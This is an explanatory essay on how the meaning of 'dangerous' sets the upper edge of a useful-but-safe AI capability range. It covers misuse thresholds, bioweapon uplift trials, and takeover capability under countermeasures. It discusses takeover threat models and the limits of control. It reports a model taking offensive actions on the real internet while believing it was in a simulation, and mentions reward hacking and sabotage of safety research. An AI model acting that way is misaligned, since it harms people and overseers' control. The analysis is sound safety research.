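# How the Definition of Danger Sets the Upper Limit of Useful but Safe AI

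## What is the useful-but-safe range, and what sets its upper edge?

Plans for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that systems will become very useful some time before they become dangerous. The useful-but-safe range is the span of AI capability between those two points. Its lower edge is the level at which a system becomes useful enough for a stated purpose, such as research on making AI safe, and its upper edge is the level at which the system becomes dangerous. Developers could work for years with systems inside a wide range, but they might pass through a narrow one in a single round of training. If systems become dangerous before they become useful enough, the range does not exist.

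The upper edge of the safe range then depends on what "dangerous" means. A chatbot that could talk a novice through growing a pathogen might have no chance of seizing power. Whether it is inside the safe range depends on which of those harms is meant, and people who argue about whether a safe range exists do not always mean the same one. The definition matters in practice because leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that name certain levels of ability (capability thresholds) and the new safeguards a model must have once it reaches them. Each threshold is a judgement about where an upper edge lies.

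### The "sweet spot" and the "spicy zone"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the idea in his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. The essay is about the alignment problem, which is roughly how to build superintelligent AI agents and benefit from them without losing control. The underlying worry is misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

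Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help build still more capable ones. In the other, systems that people can already use safely speed up safety work, which lets people safely use stronger systems to speed it up further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. The safety work includes much more than alignment research. AI could harden the world's software against a rogue system, speed up work on vaccines and disease surveillance, or help rival states verify an agreement to slow down.

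The "sweet spot" is the zone of capability in which this work can go on without the worst danger. Frontier systems must be capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can draw that capability out of them. They must also have no option to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place, meaning everything people do to limit the harm the systems could cause. A footnote gives a stricter version, in which the systems must have no such option that would succeed with "non-trivial probability", but Carlsmith doesn't specify how much probability is trivial.

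The case for slowing down in the useful-but-safe range assumes that the world can hold AI development back for only a year or two in total. If that year comes before AI reaches the range, humans will do most of the safety research themselves. Within the range, they would have strong AI help, and above it they would be working alongside systems that could take over. Carlsmith admits that the assumption may be wrong, since an early slowdown could make later ones easier by giving governments practice. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who proposes to race to the edge of danger and stop at the last second.

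Carlsmith calls the range past the upper edge the "spicy zone". Systems there could disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. He thinks AI-assisted safety work can continue there, but that it needs a different kind of assurance. An earlier essay in the same series distinguishes option control, which shapes what an AI agent is able to do, from motivation control, which shapes what it wants. Option control is enough to prevent a takeover below the edge, but above it safety depends at least partly on the agent's motives. The situation gets worse as more routes to takeover open and as fewer systems would need to act together.

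Safety varies within the sweet spot. Systems near the top may lack the option of takeover only because of the countermeasures. If a security lapse or a budget cut removed those, the same systems would be in the spicy zone without having become more capable.

### Doubts about whether the range exists

Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether anyone will benefit from a sweet spot. On what he calls the "no sweet spot" view, any system able to improve safety radically will also be in a position to disempower humanity, even with the countermeasures. Systems could even become dangerous before they can improve safety that much. People who hold this view conclude that humans must make radical progress on alignment before AI labour is safe to use. As Carlsmith understands them, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a global halt, also doubt that present-day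 humans can make that progress, and would first want enhanced humans, for example through digital emulation of human brains.

The "no sweet spot" view is hard to refute in general, but it needs a strong premise, that any AI capable enough to help greatly is also capable enough to take over. To take over, an AI has to beat security teams, monitoring, other AI systems and eventually armies, while an AI that runs a thousand experiments on a small model has to beat none of them. Whether the premise holds depends on how good the countermeasures are and how much help counts as great. Someone who counts only fully automated alignment research as great help sets the lower edge of the range high, which leaves little room below the upper edge.

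A milder objection is that the range exists but developers will pass through it too fast for it to matter. How long the range lasts depends on how fast capability grows as well as how wide the range is. A range of 30 points on some capability scale lasts three years if systems gain 10 points a year, but six months if they gain 60. Even if the range lasts long enough, people could still fail to get useful work from the systems, because they cannot tell good safety research from bad or because misaligned systems sabotage it.

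Some evidence indicates where usefulness begins, at least for easier tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in 2026 that repairing known alignment failures suits automation because public benchmarks already measure many of them, human researchers' time is the bottleneck, and an automated researcher's errors are less likely to go unnoticed when an objective test scores the work. Most safety research has no such test. Transformer's 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* places present uses, such as monitoring models' reasoning and auditing new models, on the lowest of four levels of automation that Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton laid out. Such help may not keep up with the capabilities race.

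Opinions differ on how much more AI can help with alignment research. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that AI systems are not yet aligned well enough to take over the research, and points to unsolved problems such as dishonesty and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task its designers wanted. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sees "a real shot" at automating it safely. He would start with research that experiments or formal methods can check, then use the results to make the more conceptual research safe to automate.

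So AI becomes useful at different levels of capability for different purposes, and it makes little sense to ask whether a useful-but-safe range exists without naming the purpose. Carlsmith similarly allows that AI may become good enough to help with coordination between states before it is good enough to help with alignment research.

### What the word "dangerous" leaves open

Carlsmith's definition rests on two choices that another author could make differently. First, Carlsmith takes danger to mean takeover, so a system that could help a terrorist kill a million people may still be in the sweet spot. Second, Carlsmith takes the countermeasures as given, so the upper edge depends on the countermeasures in place as well as on the system.

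*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Kaj Sotala, 2018) suggests asking what level of a "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, an AI would need in order to be dangerous. The answer depends on how serious a risk one counts as "dangerous". It also depends on the world's defences, since an AI would need more skill in biological attack to pose a major risk to a world that is better defended against it. In the extreme case, little skill is needed, because a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war.

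The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as enough technological and other advantage to achieve complete world domination. Sotala adds a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, defined as serious damage on a global scale with ten million deaths or more. An AI could reach this threshold while far short of a decisive advantage, and might have reason to act at that point. In one of his scenarios, many misaligned systems exist, and each suspects that some rival is stronger. Each tries to seize power despite poor odds because waiting would worsen them. People contain the systems, but only after catastrophic damage. The sweet spot would admit a system with a negligible chance of taking over, but such a system could therefore still try, and kill millions even if it failed.

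A notion of danger is the kind of harm that makes a system count as dangerous. Four notions matter most for where the upper edge falls. Under misuse, a system is dangerous if it helps people cause mass harm that they could not have caused without it; researchers call this gain in ability "uplift". Under accident, it is dangerous if it does serious damage in use without anyone intending harm. Under autonomous survival, it is dangerous once it can obtain resources, run copies of itself and adjust to obstacles without human help, which is called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Under takeover, it is dangerous once it has takeover capability, meaning a real chance of disempowering humanity given the countermeasures in place.

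### A definition of the upper edge

These choices fit into one formula. Let *n* be the notion of danger. Let *E* be the deployment environment: the users, tools, security, defences and institutions that surround a system in use. Let *s* be the severity floor, the smallest harm that counts as catastrophic, and let *t* be the tolerance, the highest probability of such harm that one is willing to accept over some fixed period, say a year. Then:

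The upper edge of the useful-but-safe range, Edge(*n*, *E*, *s*, *t*), is the highest capability *c* such that, at every capability level *x* up to *c*, the probability of harm of kind *n* and severity at least *s*, given *x* and *E*, is at most *t*.

If AI becomes useful for some purpose at level *u*, the range runs from *u* to the upper edge. Its width is the edge minus *u*, and the range is empty if *u* is above the edge.

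The formula generalises a model from the essay Carlsmith wrote just before *AI for AI safety*. In that model, each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a "safety range", which reaches up to the most powerful systems it can build and deploy safely. He adds in footnotes that the model works for any fixed standard of safety, such as a given probability of failure, and extends to other risks and milder harms.

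Raising the floor *s* or the tolerance *t* can never lower the edge. In the case of *s*, this is because the harms above a high floor are a subset of the harms above a low one, so they cannot be more probable. A regulator that puts numbers on *s* and *t* has stated a risk threshold. The phrase "at every level up to *c*" matters when risk does not rise steadily. Suppose that clumsy systems at level 40 cause more accidents than polished ones at level 60, and that the risk at level 40 exceeds the tolerance. The edge then lies below 40, because a developer that climbs step by step has to run systems at 40 on its way to 60.

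When more than one notion of danger matters, the lowest of their upper edges applies, and even that can be too high because the risks can add up. If the tolerance is 1% for all catastrophic harm combined, and misuse and takeover each have a probability of 0.8%, each is within the tolerance by itself, but the total may be as high as 1.6%.

For takeover, P is ambiguous in another way. It can mean the chance that a system succeeds if it tries, or the chance that it both tries and succeeds. Suppose an attempt would succeed 10% of the time and the chance of an attempt this year is 5%. The chance of a takeover this year is then 0.5%, which is within a tolerance of 1%, but the chance of success given an attempt is ten times the tolerance. The sweet spot is defined by the chance of success given an attempt, because it is meant to be a range in which safety does not depend on what the AI wants. Takeover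 capability is defined the same way.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, capability runs from 0 to 100, the risk tolerance is 1% a year, and systems become useful enough for safety research at level 50.

| Notion of danger and environment | Usefulness begins | Upper edge | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, open access | 50 | 45 | empty |
| Misuse, limited access | 50 | 65 | 15 |
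| Takeover | 50 | 80 | 30 |

Two people could agree about every probability for an openly available system at level 60 and still disagree about whether it is safe to use. The upper edge of the safe range is level 45 for the person who fears misuse and level 80 for the person who fears takeover, so only the second would consider the system safe.

In the middle row, the model stays the same but its environment changes. Limiting access opens a useful-but-safe range 15 points wide where there was none. Access limits might include vetting users, watching for suspicious requests and guarding the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

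How strong such limits must be depends on how fast the risk rises with capability. If the chance of catastrophic misuse doubles with every 5 points over this part of the scale, it doubles four times between 45 and 65. With open access, the chance at 65 would be 16%, so the limits must cut it to a sixteenth to meet the 1% tolerance. Doubling the tolerance to 2% would move the open-access edge only from 45 to 50, where usefulness begins. If the chance instead doubled every 2.5 points, the same sixteenfold cut would raise the upper edge by 10 points rather than 20, and the useful-but-safe range would be 5 points wide.

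A developer cannot plan to stop right at the upper edge. Katja Grace, in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), argues against waiting for the last safe moment because nobody can halt development at a precise instant or tell how dangerous the newest models are. Suppose that capability on the invented scale rises 3 points a month, a halt takes four months to achieve, and tests understate capability by up to 5 points. To keep capability below 80, developers would have to start the halt when the tests read 63. If the limit were 65, they would have to start at 48, before the systems had become useful. Some commenters answered that recent US controls on the AI model Fable showed how fast a government can act. Others replied that limiting public deployment does not stop development.

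Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds that stopping gets harder as systems get more useful. Human-level AI would be worth a lot of money and would probably speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because capabilities progress is easier to measure. But he grants that AI taking people's jobs may create the political will for a pause. Whichever effect is stronger, *E* will change as capability rises, so an upper edge worked out for today's institutions may be wrong by the time a system reaches it.

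### Is capability a single quantity?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to this picture in comments on Carlsmith's essay. He wrote that treating capability as one-dimensional is an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model as long as everyone remembers that it is a toy. He objected more strongly to the idea of a safe limit. The most capable system a company could safely deploy if it did everything right, he argued, may be far more capable than any it could safely deploy given how its people actually coordinate. Different actors also have different limits, and humanity's survival depends on all of them.

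Carlsmith replied that he had named several of these complications in his previous essay, and that he had tried richer models but preferred the simple one. In that essay he calls capability "extremely multi-dimensional" but says the aim still applies, since developers can still try to stay out of the unsafe regions of capability space. He gives the point more weight in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), written in a personal capacity while he worked at Anthropic. There he warns that it can be misleading to picture progress as a single line ending in superintelligent agents. Narrow systems, less agentic systems and systems with short-term goals might give many of the same benefits with less of the danger, though he expects the trade-offs to be more severe than advocates of such "tool AI" hope.

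Wentworth is right about the scale, and his point makes the choice of notion matter more. With many skills, the upper edge becomes a boundary instead of a point, and each notion of danger has its own. Misuse may depend on knowledge of virology, and takeover on hacking and long-range planning. On the single scale of the worked example, a misuse edge at 45 rules out every useful system. With several dimensions, a developer can look for a system that is strong in mathematics and weak in virology, which would be useful to safety researchers and of little use to a poisoner. But extra dimensions don't make a system safe by themselves. Sotala, responding to people who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence is not one thing, points out that an AI does not need to excel at everything to be dangerous, only at the capabilities that matter for doing the damage.

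The formula already accounts for the complaint about different actors, because *E* includes a developer's own security and competence. Two companies might run the same model at level 70. One guards it well, so its takeover edge is 80. The other is careless, so its edge is 60. The model is then inside the useful-but-safe range at the first company but 10 points beyond it at the second, and the first company's margin does not protect anyone from the second company's copy.

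## Where does the edge fall if danger means helping people cause mass harm?

If danger means misuse, an AI system passes the upper edge when it gives dangerous people too much help. Developers turn this idea into a capability threshold by deciding who gets the help, what those people could do without it, what harm they want to cause, and how much extra ability is too much. Each decision can move the edge even if the model stays the same. Chemical and biological weapons illustrate this well because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for them.

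### The parts of a misuse threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes all four parts in its definition of the "High" level for biology and chemistry. The actor is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The harmful goal is to create a known biological or chemical threat. The uplift is too much if the model provides "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the novice to create that threat, where "counterfactual" means compared with not having the model.

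The last part of the definition is the vaguest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, points out that it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Suppose that 1,000 novices a year tried to make such a weapon. If the model enabled 0.01% of them, the chance of at least one success would be just under 10% a year. If it enabled all of them, all 1,000 would succeed. A developer who waits until models enable every novice before adding safeguards will keep releasing models without them long after models can enable 0.01%.

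The baseline for measuring uplift can stay fixed or move with the technology. Suppose each new model makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the previous model did. Each model is then only a small step up from its predecessor, but the fourth makes success nearly 2.9 times as likely as it was at the start. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models already offer, so a careless competitor can make a release easier to justify.

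How much AI can help depends on the harmful goal, because AI helps most where knowledge is the obstacle. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on chemical and biological weapons for this reason, since access to materials is the bigger obstacle to nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic prioritizes biological threats that could cause a pandemic, because an attacker using chemicals would probably need many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic harm, giving the authorities chances to notice.

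A misuse threshold of this kind caps how much the model adds to the probability of harm, whereas the formula for the upper edge caps the probability itself.

### How the choice of actor moves the edge

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for these weapons. The first concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and then use it.

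The second threshold concerns novel weapons developed by a team with some money and training. The policy calls such a team "well-resourced" and gives the example of one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from top programmes. The Risk Report says "moderately resourced". A model crosses this threshold if the team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. The weapon must be capable of harm at least on the scale of COVID-19.

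| Threshold | Who gets the help | Harmful goal | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Make and use a known weapon | The public internet |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and use a new weapon | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | Tools of 2021 |
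| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or anyone if the model can do all the work | Create a new threat, or a known one without human work | Tools of 2021 |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause significant harm | No generative AI |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause severe harm | No generative AI |

The same model can be beyond the useful-but-safe range for someone worried about lone novices and inside it for someone worried about funded teams. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having the known-weapons capability but judged that it did not cross the novel-weapons threshold. That September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the novel-weapons threshold either.

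That result also depends on how much help counts as dangerous. Anthropic called its June verdict "much less clear" than its verdicts on earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced actors. For novices, the test is only whether the model helps significantly. If Anthropic applied the same test to funded teams, Mythos 5 would probably be past that edge too. It falls short because the novel-weapons threshold requires the model to replace a scarce specialist.

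A more demanding test for skilled actors is hard to defend on the numbers alone. Suppose that 50 novices attempt an attack each year, and AI raises each one's chance of success from 0.001% to 0.02%. This twentyfold uplift adds just under one percentage point to the yearly probability of an attack. Now suppose that a single expert team makes an attempt and AI raises its chance from 5% to 10%. Its chance only doubles, but that adds five points. A developer that tolerates one added point could accept the novices' uplift but not the team's. The best reply is that a funded team might be able to hire a specialist anyway, in which case the model adds little. Whether it could depends on the labour market for weapons scientists, which tests on a model cannot measure.

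A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for biology and chemistry if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches that level if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or new threat without human intervention, in which case the user's skill hardly matters. OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a High model and during the development of a Critical one. Under its framework, the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards. The 2025 definitions still seem to be in force, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, repeats the Critical definition for cybersecurity almost word for word.

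How much security is enough also depends on the actor. Google recommends only moderate protection for model weights at its critical level, because the people who would gain most from the help are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal the weights. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft at its known-weapons threshold. At its novel-weapons threshold, it wants security that would stop well-staffed attackers.

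### What the uplift studies found

Anthropic has measured uplift by giving participants two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's summary does not give the number of participants.

The control group scored 25%. People using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times, and people using the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times, which here means a score of 70%. The Opus 4 group scored below the threshold, but the reported range around its score, 50% to 76%, includes it. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards on Opus 4, and it left Sonnet 4 under lighter ones.

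Every participant with Opus 4 hit critical failures, so a plan could score well and still not work. The ratio is also sensitive to the control group's score. If people with only the internet had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the same performance with Opus 4 would have met the threshold exactly. As of February 2026, Anthropic had not repeated the trial on Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The company assumes that any model at least as capable as Opus 4 needs the stronger safeguards, and reserves the expensive trial for weaker models. This is a sensible way to assign safeguards, but it does not measure how far past the edge the newer models are.

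In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the methods. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous exchanges).

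The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction.

The partial results favour AI a little. On one of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates on that task were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group than the internet group completed the step. They also pooled the tasks in a statistical model,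 fitted after they had seen the data, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with none.

This doesn't show that AI in late 2026 gives novices little help, because the models date from mid-2025 and later ones are much stronger. The trial is also too small to detect rare successes, which may be the ones that matter. If AI let one novice in 10,000 do something that no novice could do before, a group of 77 would have less than a 1% chance of including such a person.

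Earlier public studies are weaker evidence. According to Hong and colleagues, most tested planning on paper or finding information, and the few laboratory studies were short or had no more than ten participants.

A trial with novices also cannot show whether a model meets the novel-weapons threshold, which requires that it be able to replace a world-leading specialist. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used both automated tests and tests that people had to run. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that the verdict depends heavily on the tests that people ran. The newest automated test of this capability known to the reviewers dated from May 2026, over three months before the verdict.

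### Why knowledge tests and practical trials disagree

The Virology Capabilities Test measures specialist knowledge with multiple-choice questions, some of which include images. Human experts score 22.1% on it, while Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is older than the models above, scored 39.7%. If the edge were the point where a model beats experts on a knowledge test, Sonnet 3.7 would already have been past it. But in Anthropic's planning trial, Sonnet 3.7 gave an uplift of only 1.53 times, and the edge seemed to be close to Opus 4. In the laboratory, the best models of mid-2025 had not clearly reached an edge.

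Part of the gap comes from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Test questions are also already well formed, while a novice in a lab has to work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials for one of the tasks. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but they asked for the right ones at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

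Knowledge tests and practical trials also err in different directions. A model that fails an easy knowledge test is probably far from the edge, but one that passes may still be of little use in a laboratory. A practical trial is closer to the real danger but can understate it. An attacker might have more than eight weeks, work with others and care more about the outcome than a student volunteer. The trial's results also came out six months after it ended, a long time in AI development. Small gains can also compound over many steps. Someone with an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps will complete them all 11% of the time, and raising each chance to 85% nearly doubles that to 20%. A slightly better model could therefore turn the faster progress that Hong and colleagues saw into more completed work.

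Anthropic accepts that its test scores are a poor guide to real risk. It is unsure who the attackers would be or how skilled, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and testers have to use safe substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Knowledge tests are therefore better for early warning than for locating the edge. But a developer that waited for a laboratory trial of every model would usually pass the edge before finding out where it was.

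### What makes a good tripwire?

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed a way to choose thresholds before models reach them. He calls them "tripwires", and a developer that adopts one promises to delay development or deployment, if necessary, until the required safeguards are in place. He gives five criteria for a good tripwire:

1. It connects to a plausible threat. A widely deployed model with the capability and no special safeguards would add to the risks that society already faces.
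2. Cutting the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards, such as refusals that users cannot get around or strong protection of model weights.
3. Without them, the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice.
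5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The third criterion requires the damage to stay high after society has reacted, which excludes more than it seems to. AI might be very useful for fraud, for example, but early cases would lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps before the losses became enormous. Under a related requirement, OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if its harms would be immediate once they occur or could not feasibly be repaired.

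The fourth criterion addresses the vagueness of phrases such as "meaningful assistance". In one of Karnofsky's limit evals, a model guides an amateur all the way through a safe task that is as hard as making a weapon of mass destruction. The trial by Hong and colleagues is broadly similar. Even if a model did well on such a test, that would not prove it is dangerous in the real world, but Karnofsky argues that developers should then act as if it might be, because they would have no practical way left to find out.

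Karnofsky also has separate tripwires for different actors, which a single biological threshold would not distinguish. One concerns advice that would let a non-expert produce and release a catastrophic weapon, and another concerns help that would let a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging weapons than it otherwise could.

### Should misuse set the edge?

One argument for letting misuse set the edge is that an obedient model with no aims of its own could help cause mass harm by assisting a single malicious user. A developer's safeguards must therefore hold against every user who tries to get past them. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons before. Anthropic notes that such attacks have been rare and have caused limited casualties, but also that biological attacks are hard to defend against and may come with little warning. AI will probably also reach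 the misuse edge before the takeover edge, because giving advice takes less ability than overcoming the world's countermeasures.

The case against this limit is that developers can contain misuse without giving up the capability. They can train a model to refuse, block dangerous exchanges with classifiers, and give vetted biologists fuller access. Anthropic does all three. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company commits to at least this level of protection at its weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Misuse also requires a bad actor with access. Google requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment, but not for internal deployment or further development. A company that wanted AI mainly for its own safety research could therefore run a model well past the misuse edge if it guarded the weights and trusted its staff.

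Events in 2026 fit this view. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model broadly.

Some critics doubt that misuse deserves so much attention. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls biological, chemical and cyber misuse "relatively low-stakes", at least for models that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw. Small-scale misuse would probably come first, people would notice, and the company could act. This is reasonable to expect with cybercrime, where attackers make many attempts and most do limited damage. It is much less reasonable with a pathogen that spreads, because the first successful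 attack might be catastrophic. A company also can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Containment can also block useful work. Harmless research and weapons work can look alike, and skilled attackers exploit the resemblance. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries for this reason when it released the model. People in other fields could use Fable 5, but biologists lost most of its value in their own. If the purpose of a useful-but-safe range is to speed up vaccine development, such a safeguard gives up much of the capability it was meant to preserve.

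Safeguards also work only where developers apply them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's contractors had used its models for eleven months without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so the added risk was probably small. But an estimate of the misuse edge that assumed the classifiers covered every user would have been too high throughout that period.

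## Where does the edge fall if danger means being able to take over?

The takeover edge probably lies above the misuse edge, since a system would have to succeed while people, institutions and other AI systems tried to stop it. It is also harder to locate, because nobody can test for it by letting a system try to take over. Developers look for abilities that would probably appear before the ability to take over.

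### An option, whether or not the system would use it

An AI system is capable of takeover if its attempt to disempower humanity would have a non-trivial probability of success, whether or not it would make such an attempt. Similarly, an army may be able to overthrow the government it serves even if it is loyal.

An incident in 2026 shows why we need to ask separately what a model is trying to do and what it could do. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the real internet. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary in its environment. When researchers edited the transcript to make that evidence plainer, the model still attacked. Anthropic called such actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because its models never stopped trying to solve the exercises. That is some fairly reassuring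 evidence that the model was not trying to take over, but it does not settle what the model could do if it had a worse goal.

"Non-trivial probability" is vague about whether it covers one attempt or many, and this can move the edge. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. If the system could make 100 independent attempts before anyone reacted, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 9.5%. If people shut the system down after the first failure, the chance would stay at 0.1%. A sensible definition has to count every attempt the system could make before people stopped it, including attempts by other copies of the same model.

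### What a takeover would require

To take over, a system would have to plan over long periods, acquire the means to act in the world, defeat or outlast its opponents, and then keep its position. Keeping its position includes keeping its hardware running, which today takes power stations, factories and many cooperative people.

To take over, an AI would also have to be reliable. Gus Skorburg argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026) that the gap between what AI agents can do and what they do dependably protects people from a sudden takeover for now, though he doesn't expect the gap to last. If a plan has 500 steps and one failed step ruins it, the plan succeeds less than 1% of the time when each step works 99% of the time, but about 61% of the time when each step works 99.9% of the time. A real system could recover from some failures, and its opponents would adapt, but the example shows how a modest-looking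 improvement in reliability could carry a system across this edge quite suddenly. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists as a limitation that the relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

People may also give AI some of the means to take over. In its February report, Anthropic considered how likely a model would be to do serious damage from inside an organisation that relies on it. The company would consider such damage very unlikely if the model could not reliably do complex technical work and humans were heavily involved in checking what it did. It would consider the damage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. By the same reasoning, a system that already writes a government's software and drafts its decisions has less left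 to seize, so the takeover edge can fall as people come to depend on AI, even if the models do not improve.

### Stand-ins for a test that nobody can run

A developer can't test whether a model could take over by letting it try to overthrow a state, the way it can watch a student try to grow cells with the model's help. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. She also thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster.

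That possibility is behind one of Anthropic's stand-ins for takeover capability, automated research and development (R&D). The company worries about rapid automated progress in any important technical field, especially AI. Such progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries if humans controlled it, or the AI systems could start a catastrophe if they had dangerous goals of their own. A system that cannot take over might also help build one that can, before people have had time to strengthen their defences.

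*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* offers one way to measure progress towards this point. It compares an AI's usefulness for building more powerful AI to the effect of speeding up a company's employees. A "3x AI" is as useful as making the employees work three times as fast when they have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023.

Tripling the speed of labour does not triple the speed of progress, because researchers also need computing power. The post attributes about two fifths of AI progress to software. Let *m* be the speed-up of labour and *t* the share of the gain that a shortage of computing power takes away. Then:

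Overall speed-up = 3/5 + 2/5 × [1 + (*m* − 1) × (1 − *t*)]

With *m* = 3 and *t* = 25%, progress is 1.6 times as fast. For a 10x AI, the post's estimate is about 3.2 times, which implies that the shortage causes a larger loss, about 39%. The threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI assistance. On this formula, a doubling needs a labour speed-up of 3.5 times if computing power is not a constraint, 4.3 times if *t* is 25% and 6 times if *t* is 50%. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore be on different sides of the threshold because one of them is short of chips.

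A commenter on the post pointed out a further gap. A model might be poor at the work human researchers usually do but extremely good at mass-producing training tasks for other models. It would then rate low for labour but might still set off very fast progress. The commenter thought this unlikely in the near term. In reply, the post's author suggested also counting any AI that makes overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast.

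This threshold is also hard to locate by testing models. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier R&D projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish the upper limit of its abilities.

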